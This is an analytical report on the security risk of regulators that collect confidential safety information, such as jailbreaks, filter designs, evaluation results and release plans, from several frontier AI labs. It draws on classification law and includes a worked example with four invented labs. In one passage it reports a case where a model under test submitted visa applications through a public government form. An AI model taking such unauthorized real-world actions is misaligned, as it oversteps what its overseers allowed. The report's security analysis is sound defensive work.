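# The aggregation risk of a regulator that holds information from every frontier AI lab

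## Who collects information from frontier AI labs, and what they collect

Aggregation risk is the added harm that becomes possible when many sensitive items are held in one place. Intelligence agencies have long worried about it, partly because of the mosaic theory, the claim that items harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. The same worry now applies to information from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several governments have set up bodies to test these models and collect information from the labs about their plans and accidents. In this report, an overseer is any public body that receives non-public information from frontier labs, whether or not it has legal powers over them.

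Suppose one such office keeps files on five rival labs, and a foreign intelligence service has the people for only one serious break-in this year. Breaking into a lab would give the service detailed material on that lab's work, such as code, internal messages and perhaps the model itself. Breaking into the office would give it less detail on each lab but cover all five, often in matching form because the same testers ran the same tests on each. Everything the office holds about one lab is a single-lab file. The five files, with any comparisons the staff have made between them, are the combined file. The better target depends on what the files contain, how well each target is guarded, and how much more a reader learns from five files than from one. The people who design oversight have to weigh the same factors when they decide whether seeing every lab at once is worth the extra exposure.

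Five is a realistic number of labs, since five American labs have agreed to let a single US agency test their models. The contents of the imagined files are less realistic.

### Results, arguments and plans

An evaluation result is a finding from testing what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. For instance, a tester might find that a version of a model without refusal training broke into a practice network in seven of ten attempts, and that rewording the request in a certain way got the ordinary version to help too. A rival lab would like to know the success rate, and anyone who learned the rewording could use it to misuse the model until the lab fixed the weakness.

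A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lab might argue that its model can be sold to the public because a novice learns little from it about making a pathogen, and because a filter blocks nearly all dangerous questions. A good safety case has to support both claims, so it also shows what the lab is relying on and where the evidence is weak.

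A roadmap is a lab's non-public plan for training, computing power and releases. For example, a lab might plan to finish training its next model in March on a new cluster and start selling it in June. Officials already hear some of this in conversation. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the previous week to discuss the planned tests and his company's upcoming models.

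### How far testers can see into a model

How much an outside evaluator learns depends on how much access the lab gives. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. To help fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels and lists the documents that should come with each.

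With black-box access, the tester sends questions to the model and reads its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning. The lab may also supply snapshots from earlier in training or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, and may let the tester turn off the safety filters. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The tester can see log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next word) and the filters' responses, and can train the model further on data they choose. White-box access adds the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works), the gradients used to train it, and the ability to probe the filters separately. Testers want grey-box or white-box access because they cannot try everything a user might type, so questions alone can miss a dangerous ability.

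The documents get more sensitive as the level of access rises. At the first level, which Charnock and colleagues call AL1, black-box access comes with "minimal" information. This includes the topics and sources the lab left out of the training data, the dual-use topics it kept in, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the tools the model can use, and some assertions about the lab's internal tests. These assertions can be brief. For example, OpenAI once gave the evaluator METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

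AL1 covers more than the word "minimal" suggests. It also includes the architecture of the lab's filters, the logic by which the model refuses, and figures for how well the filters perform. Charnock and colleagues include these because the Code expects outside evaluators to judge whether safeguards work, which they can't do without this information. Someone who stole the AL1 material would probably look for these details first.

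AL2 pairs grey-box access with a detailed account of the lab's evaluation methods, its settings for running the model, and its non-public configurations for tools and data. AL3 pairs white-box access with something close to the full dossier:

- internal evaluation reports and transcripts
- a breakdown of the training data and of how the lab selected it
- the design of the software that turns the model into an agent
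- the thresholds at which filters trigger, and the hostile prompts the lab uses in safety training
- the rules on which employees can reach which systems

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier lab that appeared to have disclosed training data beyond AL1, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think AL2 is achievable because non-disclosure agreements and technical controls can handle the remaining security risk. That argument is plausible for one evaluator working with one lab, but weaker for a regulator that holds AL2 information from every lab. They also warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

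None of these levels requires a lab to hand over its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and strip out its safeguards. A tester who works through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to the lab's servers, where the weights stay. Even white-box testing can be done this way, or on the lab's premises. So a spy who steals an overseer's files will normally get documents about the models, but not the models themselves. However, researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and architecture, and Charnock and colleagues caution that deeper access could let someone reconstruct parameters. Both require actively working with a live connection to the model, which stolen documents don't provide.

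### The American bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the widest coverage. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes, and the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). All of this is voluntary, but it can involve detailed information. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both CAISI and its British counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of safeguard architecture, classifier scores and documented vulnerabilities.

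By autumn 2026, the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The budget has to cover both testing and protecting whatever information the testers keep, though its size is poor evidence of how secure that information is.

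A second channel dates from June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build, among other things, a classified benchmarking process, in consultation with White House and Commerce officials. The process measures how good AI models are at hacking and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.

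The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A lab can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it would, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government choose together. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to those partners, which may come before any public launch. Section 3 also bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing.

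A lab that gives the government access to a model for a set period before release also reveals its release date, so officials learn part of every participating lab's roadmap even if no lab files one. The White House order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", where insider risk means staff who steal or leak. These are the right categories, but the order doesn't specify where officials store what they learn, how long they keep it, or whether they keep different labs' results together.

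The framework presumably settles some of this, but outsiders cannot check. A White House official announced on August 3 that it was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The categories of ability that make a model "covered" are also secret, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out. There is a fair case for classifying the benchmarks, but it is harder to see why the retention rules, if any exist, should be secret too.

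Commentators disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued a month before the order that the administration had no authority to compel vetting. By August, the Center for American Progress had published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. The legal question matters less to a spy than whether labs feel able to refuse, because if they don't, the government's files will cover all of them.

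The third American channel is incident reporting. On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, declared that labs must report and fix security incidents involving their models. The statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It was prompted by Anthropic's admission that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build the reporting system, which is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model past its safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A report of a new jailbreak is effectively an evaluation result, so a system that gathers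 such reports from every lab would hold a combined record of the labs' weak points.

Section 2 of the June order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in which AI companies can take part. It covers flaws in other people's software, so it adds little to the information held on any lab, though details of unpatched flaws are worth stealing.

### Britain, the European Union and the states

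The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, also by agreement with the labs. It can receive a lot of information but have little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to new models also depends on the US government. In September 2026, the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This was the second time in a month that AISI had gone without an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits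 Times (2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, mostly receives documents. Labs may sign the Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Office a framework for managing severe risks, a report on each covered model before it reaches the market, and notice of serious incidents. The model report must justify the lab's judgment that the remaining risks are acceptable, which makes it closer to a safety case than anything other overseers routinely receive.

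American states have also begun to collect information from frontier AI labs. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

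The main overseers and their holdings, as of December 2026:

| Body | Information received | Is supply voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Pre-release access to models from five American labs; safeguard designs and known weaknesses from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| NSA and other agencies under the June 2026 order (US) | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; classified results on hacking ability | Yes in the order's text; critics disagree |
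| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Reports of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | No, but without stated penalties |
| AISI (UK) | Pre-release access to models; safeguard designs and known weaknesses from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Risk frameworks, model reports, notices of serious incidents | Signing the Code is voluntary; the AI Act's duties are not |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of internal risk assessments | No |

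### The distance from a complete file

No existing body is close to holding everything from every lab. CAISI receives information from a broad range of labs, but the exchanges on public record concern models and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues do not include roadmaps among the kinds of information they classify. The AI Office gets the fullest written arguments, but only from labs that do business in Europe, and Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

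Labs in other countries are the largest gap in what overseers collect. The five companies with CAISI agreements are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so an overseer can download and test them without asking the lab, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025. These tests give the overseer evaluation results, but no information about the lab's plans or its own safety arguments. The results are also less worth stealing, because a foreign intelligence service can download the same weights and run its own tests.

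In the United States, this information is spread across several agencies, which may offer some protection, but it is becoming less dispersed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross is also one of the officials the NSA director must consult on covered models, and he will help run the task force's working group on a safety pledge that AI chief executives signed in September. The files may well stay on separate systems, but the same few White House officials are involved with a growing share of them.

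## How classification rules treat compiled information

American officials have long disagreed about whether gathering documents in one place makes them more secret, partly because the question covers two different situations. In a mosaic, the items are harmless until someone combines them. In an accumulation, the items are already sensitive, and losing many does more damage than losing one.

Suppose a power company's public filing shows a big new grid connection, a supplier announces when it will ship a large order of chips to the same town, and a frontier lab advertises jobs there. None of this is secret, but together these facts form a mosaic, from which a reader may work out when the lab's next training cluster will start up. Twenty stolen reports, each describing a different weakness in a lab's safeguards, are an accumulation. The spy who steals them has twenty weaknesses to exploit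 instead of one, and doesn't have to piece anything together.

To prevent a mosaic, an agency has to find and withhold the piece that reveals the secret. Withholding one piece of an accumulation barely helps, so the agency has to protect the whole collection better or keep less of it.

### The test in Executive Order 13526

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current American classification rules. Its three levels depend on how much harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only certain officials, called original classification authorities, can classify something for the first time, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into one of eight categories.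 Two of these could cover material from frontier labs: scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security.

Section 1.7(e) deals with compilations, which are existing items gathered from several sources into one document or collection. Officials may classify a compilation of "individually unclassified" items if it reveals an additional association or relationship, and if that association or relationship passes a two-part test:

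1. It meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

Under this test, officials who want to classify a compilation have to identify a new fact that a reader could learn only from the whole. The compilation's size is not a sufficient reason. Section 1.7(e) therefore covers mosaics, and there is no equivalent rule for accumulations, such as a hundred Confidential papers that might together deserve Secret protection. An official who wanted to classify those papers as Secret would have to rely on the general definitions of damage, and under section 1.2(c) would have to choose the lower level if there was significant doubt.

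The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, applied it in a notice on appeals dated August 17, 2026 (ISOO (2026), *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*). In an accompanying post, *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, ISOO again named the order as the source of the classification rules.

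The previous order contained the same two-part test in the same wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in a post about Navy instructions issued in July 2008. The Navy had told its classifiers to consider compilations when they updated their guides, because its networks now carried so much data. The Federation called classification by compilation a disputed area that lends itself to misuse, since it takes even more subjective judgment than ordinary classification.

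The order binds only American agencies, so AISI and the EU AI Office follow other rules. It also doesn't cover a lab's documents just because the lab considers them confidential. A roadmap that a lab shows to CAISI stays unclassified, however valuable it is to competitors, unless an authorized official decides that its release would damage national security.

### The mosaic argument in court

The mosaic argument entered the case law through *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a dispute over whether the CIA could review a former officer's writings before publication. A federal appeals court reasoned that the importance of one item often depends on knowing many others, so a detail that "may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broader view. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), another appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to "the construction of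 a mosaic", in which analysts fit together thousands of innocuous pieces. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, quotes both passages in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that reviews the older cases.

The *Halkin* judges also repeated the *Marchetti* passage about trivial details, and the Supreme Court quoted it from *Halkin* in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*. Courts have relied heavily on the passage. It is a reasonable description of how a good analyst thinks, but it isn't evidence of how often foreign analysts piece together a full picture from such details.

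Most later cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. Its first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified information. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), Halperin requested the number and exact titles of two series of policy memoranda that the council had issued since January 20, 1969. The council drew up a list but refused to release it, because it included classified titles and showed the order in which the memoranda appeared. Halperin then asked for the unclassified titles alone, and the council refused again.

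The council's staff secretary argued in an affidavit that the unclassified titles "in their totality" would show a foreign analyst which issues gravely concerned the United States and how the government reacted to world events. The court agreed that the council could classify the whole list, but left Halperin free to ask for any unclassified document that gave the titles in "scrambled" order and edited form. The judge was apparently more worried about the sequence than the titles. An analyst who has the dates can match each memorandum to world events that week.

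In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for four readiness ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation explicitly said that a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army claimed that this applied only to the raw data. It also argued that compiling the full set of ratings made the information more sensitive.

The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings. It pointed out that different people could each ask about one unit and then combine the answers. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and stopped answering. The appeals court reversed, relying on affidavits from three generals and on the deference courts give an agency when it interprets its own rules.

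Right after refusing the reporter, the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings Confidential. That undercuts its argument about compilations. By classifying each rating, the Army admitted that if 168 harmless ratings did add up to a secret, it could not protect that secret while handing out ratings one at a time. Quist's chapter also finds the "added factor" unconvincing, because the Army's combat potential was just what a reader could deduce from the ratings.

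Courts haven't always sided with the agency. In 1976 a federal court ordered the Defense Department to release every unclassified entry in an index of research reports, which meant the whole index, since all the titles were unclassified. The department had classified the index because the titles together showed research trends. In 1987, in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, an appeals court accepted the compilation argument for a similar publication but sent the case back for more facts, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalog that anyone could read in a public library.

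The Department of Justice now treats compilation and mosaic as related but separate grounds for secrecy. Compilation concerns government items that reveal something as a group, and mosaic concerns what a government item reveals when someone combines it with public information. In a 2017 case about State Department records, for example, the department argued that an expert on American diplomacy could use the published names in an alphabetical list of countries to predict the secret name that filled a gap.

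### Quist's case against classifying mere compilations

Quist (1991), writing from inside the classification system in a paper also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued that a compilation should be unclassified if every item in it, including the context, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. If it is classified anyway, the government pays to protect something that an adversary can assemble for itself, and its own staff stop taking the labels seriously.

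The rule follows from what nuclear classifiers call the keystone principle, under which nobody may divide classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. Quist compares a secret to a photograph cut up into a jigsaw puzzle. If the photograph is secret, at least one key piece must be secret too, so that nobody can complete the picture from the others. If a compilation of unclassified items does reveal a secret, someone earlier failed to classify a key piece. The remedy is to classify that piece, because classifying only the compilation would leave the separate items unprotected.

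Quist also argues that compiling unclassified items does no damage, because each item does zero damage by definition and any number of zeros adds up to zero. This argument is much weaker, because it assumes that the damage from a compilation is the sum of the damage from its separate items, which proponents of the mosaic theory deny.

The keystone principle does not depend on adding, but it is hard for classifiers to apply. Quist wants them to assume that every reader is highly qualified and knows all the related public information. In practice, they have to foresee every combination such a reader might try, including combinations with facts not yet published. Section 1.7(e) lets officials act on a combination they failed to foresee, as long as they still control the pieces.

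Officials who classify a whole collection also have to decide how complete a list can be before it becomes secret. Quist's chapter describes a puzzle that another classification specialist posed in 1982. If the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, is a list of 23 classified? What about 498, or 499? Actual guides for secure communications equipment had the same flaw. They allowed individual inventory reports to stay unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" list, without saying whether that meant 75 percent or 99 percent. The staff who apply such guides are not supposed to make new classification decisions, but they have to make one every time they decide that a list is nearly complete.

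Quist considered an exception for compilations that took a great deal of work, since classifying them would force an adversary to repeat that work. A Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years could have served as the threshold. He rejected the idea because the government keeps scientific data secret to make adversaries use expert time, whereas a compilation takes only clerical time. AI agents that can search and sort public records have reduced the clerical time needed, which strengthens his conclusion.

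Quist makes an exception where the compiler has added expert judgment. A clerk can copy every highway distance in a state into one table, but only an expert can pick out the reliable measurements from a mass of published data or explain which results are wrong. Officials should judge the expert's contribution like any other information, and may classify it if it is secret in itself or reveals a secret when read alongside the existing items. The chapter quotes similar guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which lets officials classify the fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose or that it represents an official evaluation.

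### Adding up the damage

So far the items have been unclassified. Quist also asks whether a large enough pile of Confidential items should become Secret, which is the problem of accumulation. The usual rule is that a compilation takes the level of its most secret item, however many items there are. To see when that might be too low, he gives each level a number on an arbitrary scale of damage:

- a Confidential item does damage of 1
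- a Secret item does damage of 100
- a Top Secret item does damage of 10,000

On this scale, losing 100 different Confidential items does as much damage as losing one Secret item, so a compilation of 100 such items should be Secret. Likewise, a compilation of 100 different Secret items should be Top Secret. The items have to be different because repetition adds little damage. For example, losing a list of 100 codes that all open the same computer system does hardly more damage than losing one of the codes.

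As an example of the rule, suppose the imagined office has files on five labs, each lab has supplied 20 different items, each item does damage of 1, and officials have classified the contents as Confidential.

| What the store holds | Different items | Total damage | Level under Quist's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's file | 20 | 20 | Confidential |
| Four labs' files | 80 | 80 | Confidential |
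| Five labs' files, with no overlap | 100 | 100 | Secret |
| Five labs' files, with one jailbreak described in all five | 96 | 96 | Confidential |

The combined file reaches the threshold, although no single-lab file comes near it. Five reports in the last row describe the same jailbreak, so they count as one item and the total drops by four.

The cutoff between 96 and 100 isn't meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary and real Confidential items differ a lot in how much damage they would do. If each item in the example did damage of 5, a single lab's 20 items would already reach 100. The sum also leaves out anything a reader could learn only by comparing the labs. But the example does show that a store can need stronger protection than any of the files in it, even if the files reveal nothing new together. Without the store, a spy would need five thefts to do the same damage.

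Quist thinks the rule is sound in theory but very hard to use. At the Department of Energy, staff with an "L" clearance may see Confidential nuclear information but not Secret nuclear information. If one of them reads a report with 60 Confidential items and later reads another with 50 different ones, that person knows 110 items, which together count as Secret under the rule even though neither report does. The security office would constantly have to get employees a higher clearance or penalize whoever handed over the second report. The 1991 paper concludes that these difficulties "seem to preclude its use".

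An older practice may suit an overseer better. The paper quotes a 1950 letter in which the Atomic Energy Commission told a contractor to give a set of files Top Secret protection if someone could combine the Secret papers in it to work out Top Secret facts. Quist calls this improper classification, because by the keystone principle some of the papers should have been Top Secret themselves. But the practice would let an overseer protect the server that holds all five labs' files at the higher level while its staff kept handling each document at the lower one. Someone with access could still collect 100 items by reading them one at a time, but an outsider who tried to break in would face defenses suited to the whole collection.

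### When an overseer compares the labs

An overseer usually does more than store the information it receives. In the example, five labs reported the same jailbreak, which counts once under Quist's rule. If a staff member reads the five reports, sees that they describe the same technique, and records that it works on every major American model, the record contains information that no lab could have gotten from its own file. That information may be more useful to an attacker than any single report.

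Deciding that different labs' results for a technique match also counts as added judgment. It takes expertise, because the labs may have described the technique in different words and tested it under different conditions. Ranking the labs' safeguards takes judgment too, because someone has to decide which results are reliable enough to compare. Officials could classify a document containing either kind of analysis at whatever level its contents warranted, without relying on the 100-item rule, even if it drew on only five Confidential items.

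The comparison would probably qualify under section 1.7(e) as well, if the underlying reports were unclassified, because it reveals a relationship between the labs that no single report reveals. Officials would still have to show that releasing it could damage national security, which seems easier for a jailbreak that works on every lab's models than for a ranking that would only embarrass one company.

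Copying is hard to distinguish from judging, however. A clerk who files the labs' reports alphabetically has added nothing. But the *Halperin* court treated dates and sequence as important, and Quist accepts that they added substance to the council's list. An overseer that puts its test results in date order may therefore also have added something, because the order could show how quickly each lab is advancing.

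AI tools make compiled information even harder to classify. In March 2026, ISOO (2026) issued *Responsible Use of Classified National Security Information and Controlled Unclassified Information with Artificial Intelligence*. ISOO expects agencies to use AI to manage their information at scale and requires them to follow the 2009 order when they do, but its guidance has no specific instructions on compilations. If an official asks an AI system which lab has the weakest filters, the system may produce an expert comparison in seconds, and nobody will have decided how secret that comparison is unless someone reviews it.

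### Why critics distrust mosaic claims and judges accept them

David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Yale Law Journal, 2005) was the first detailed study of the theory. Pozen accepted that the theory is essentially valid but objected that agencies had used it in ways nobody could disprove, that this conflicted with the text and purpose of FOIA, and that it invited abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguished the theory as a fact about the world, which hardly anyone disputes, from the theory as an argument for secrecy, which is how the government usually uses it.

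The argument is hard to test. An agency can claim that some adversary might hold other pieces that would make this one revealing. The requester doesn't know what those pieces are, and the agency can reasonably refuse to list them, since a list would help the adversary assemble them. If the agency releases the item and nothing bad happens, it can still claim that nobody has put the pieces together yet. The argument also has no natural limit, because almost any record could be a piece of something. Charles Davis, a researcher on freedom of information, told Defense Media Network that the theory is so ambiguous that agencies could use it to justify withholding material. According to Just Security, the government invoked it against FOIA requests more and more often after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

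The FBI once tried to test mosaic theory. Its director, William Webster, described the test, called "Operation Mosaic", in a 1982 article, and Judge Williams recounted it in a 2019 appeals court opinion. The requester in that case wanted the FBI's records on how it thought about and used mosaic theory. According to Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the bureau had identified each numbered file as either irrelevant to the request or destroyed. The court ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained its response.

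Judges defer to agencies for several reasons, which the Department of Justice has collected from decades of rulings. Any prediction of harm from a release is somewhat speculative, so courts ask only whether the agency's judgment is reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith. Judges lack expertise in intelligence, and one appeals court described the judiciary as "in an extremely poor position to second-guess" the executive on national security. A mistaken release is also impossible to undo. Courts give outside opinions little weight, even those of former officials. In one case, a judge rejected the view of a former ambassador who had written some of the records.

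Deference has limits, at least in principle. Courts must still decide whether an agency has met its burden, and they can demand sworn explanations or an index of what the agency withheld, or inspect the documents privately. In 2021 an appeals court rejected the claim that deference means judges abandon their role. But another appeals court has called private inspection a last resort in national security cases, which leaves many requesters with only the agency's word.

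Pozen argued that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely, and this seems right. A judge's lack of expertise is a good reason not to overrule an agency on how much damage a leak would do, but a much weaker reason not to ask which inference the agency fears. The agency can explain the inference to the court in private, and a judge who knows little about intelligence can still check whether each step follows from the last.

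### Confidential stores and published reports

The overseer's confidential store is mainly a case of accumulation. Most of what it holds, such as jailbreaks, filter thresholds and accounts of weak safeguards, would do damage on its own if stolen. Some items will also reveal more when a reader compares them across labs, and the overseer's own notes may already contain those comparisons, but the store would need strong protection even without these added risks.

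American law fits this situation badly. Much of the regulator's store may be confidential only in the commercial sense, and therefore unclassified. Section 1.7(e) could apply to it, but only if the files together reveal a new relationship, however much damage their theft would do. Quist's objection to classifying compilations also fits poorly, because it assumes that adversaries can get the unclassified items anyway, and the labs' documents are locked away. A regulator that sets its security by the classification of each document could easily underprotect the store.

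An overseer removes whatever is sensitive by itself before publishing a report, so the remaining danger is that readers can combine the report with other public information to learn something sensitive, which is called the mosaic effect. Suppose an overseer reports that four of the five labs passed a test of their biological safeguards and doesn't name the one that failed. If four labs have announced that they passed, any reader can identify the fifth, and an attacker knows which model to try. The overseer could leave out the count, or wait to publish it until the fifth lab has fixed the problem.

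Even this kind of caution can go too far, since almost any sentence about a lab could help someone guess something. Pozen's criticism suggests a practical rule. Before withholding a finding as part of a mosaic, the overseer should write down the other facts a reader would need and what the reader could then conclude. In the example, this takes two lines, which a reviewer with access to the file could check in a few minutes.

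## What files from several labs reveal together

A thief who has a regulator's file on one lab may gain a lot or almost nothing from the file on a second lab, depending on the type of information it contains. A list of jailbreaks for one lab's models is useful by itself, but a test score means little until the thief can compare it with another lab's score. To judge how dangerous its combined files are, a regulator therefore has to assess what each type of information adds when it is combined across labs.

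### How two files combine

One way to measure the value of information is by how much it improves a decision. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds both help, but each is worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are each worth more once the commuter has the other, because neither is a good guide to rain on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close.

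Stolen files can combine in the same ways. Let V(A) be how much file A improves the thief's decision compared with having no file, and V(A and B) be the improvement from having both.

- The files are redundant if V(A and B) is less than V(A) + V(B).
- They are additive if V(A and B) equals V(A) + V(B).
- They are complementary if V(A and B) is greater than V(A) + V(B).

Coin tosses give an extreme example of each case. Suppose the thief wants to know how one coin landed, and both files report it. Either file gives the answer, so the other adds nothing. Suppose instead that each file reports a different coin, and the thief wants to know whether the two coins match. One file leaves the odds at 50-50, but both together give the answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives values for a puzzle of this kind. Each signal is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 1/4, the maximum for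 information about a fair coin on the paper's scale.

Most real files mix redundant and complementary information. Chen and Waggoner describe two signals that each contain a copy of the same fact and half of a puzzle. The signals are substitutes, their word for redundant, if the copied fact matters slightly more to the reader, and complements if the puzzle does. They also show that, with few exceptions, no signals are substitutes for every decision. So an overseer can't call a type of document redundant without saying what a thief wants to find out.

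Quist's rule for adding up damage allows for redundant items but not for complementary ones.

### Four invented labs

Suppose an overseer ran the same hacking test in January on unreleased models from four labs. Its files also record when each lab plans to release its model and which outside company supplies the lab's safety filter.

| Lab | Hacking score out of 100 | Planned release | Filter supplier |
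|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62 | March 10 | P |
| Birch | 71 | April 2 | Q |
| Cedar | 58 | March 24 | P |
| Elm | 69 | June 15 | P |

A thief who steals only Birch's file learns that the lab's next model scored 71, that it will come out on April 2 and that supplier Q makes its filter. The thief can't tell whether 71 is a good score for a frontier lab.

With Birch's and Elm's files, the thief can see that Birch is two points ahead and will release more than ten weeks earlier. These two labs use different suppliers, so their files wouldn't reveal that supplier P serves several labs, though half of the possible pairs of files would.

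With all four files, the thief learns that Birch leads the group, that Elm is close behind despite releasing last, and that none of the four labs plans a release between April 2 and June 15. The thief also learns that breaking into supplier P could expose three labs' filters. Three files would not show which lab leads the group, because the fourth might be ahead.

The next table gives numbers for three questions. The first is which lab leads, assuming the thief initially considers every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. The second is when each lab will release its model. The third concerns a thief whose real goal is to break into a lab, who has the resources for one attempt and will succeed only if that lab's defenses are weak. Each lab has a one-in-four chance of having weak defenses, and its file shows whether they are weak.

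| Files stolen | Chance of naming the leading lab | Release dates known | Chance of breaking into a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 41% | 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 58% | 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 68% |

The files are complementary for identifying the leading lab, since each one helps more than the one before. Release dates are additive, because each lab's dates are as useful alone as they are alongside the others. The files are redundant for choosing a lab to attack. A thief who finds one poorly defended lab doesn't need to find another, and if three of four labs turn out to be well defended, the thief will attack the fourth whatever its file contains.

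The complementary effect, meaning what a thief gains by comparing the files, is fairly small here. One file raises the thief's chance of naming the leader by about 16 percentage points. If the effects simply added up, four files would raise it by a little over 60 points, but the actual rise is 75. Most of the damage from losing all four files would come from what each file reveals on its own, and only a modest part from comparing them.

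### Evaluation results

A rival state that steals one lab's results learns that a model can do something, which may be valuable even if the state doesn't learn how. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) cites the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. It also warns that pre-release results could alert competitors to coming products and lead them to rush their own releases.

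The tester's methods may also be worth stealing. Testers often need special techniques to bring out a dangerous ability, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that these techniques could help people misuse other models, including future ones. Combining several labs' files adds little here, because an overseer that uses the same techniques on every lab's models will describe them in each lab's file.

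As the invented example shows, results from every lab reveal more together than separately because they show how the labs rank and how large the gaps between them are. This works only if the tests match. If Alder and Birch had measured hacking in different ways, the thief could not reliably compare their numbers. An overseer that gives every lab the same test therefore makes the results more useful both for oversight and to a thief.

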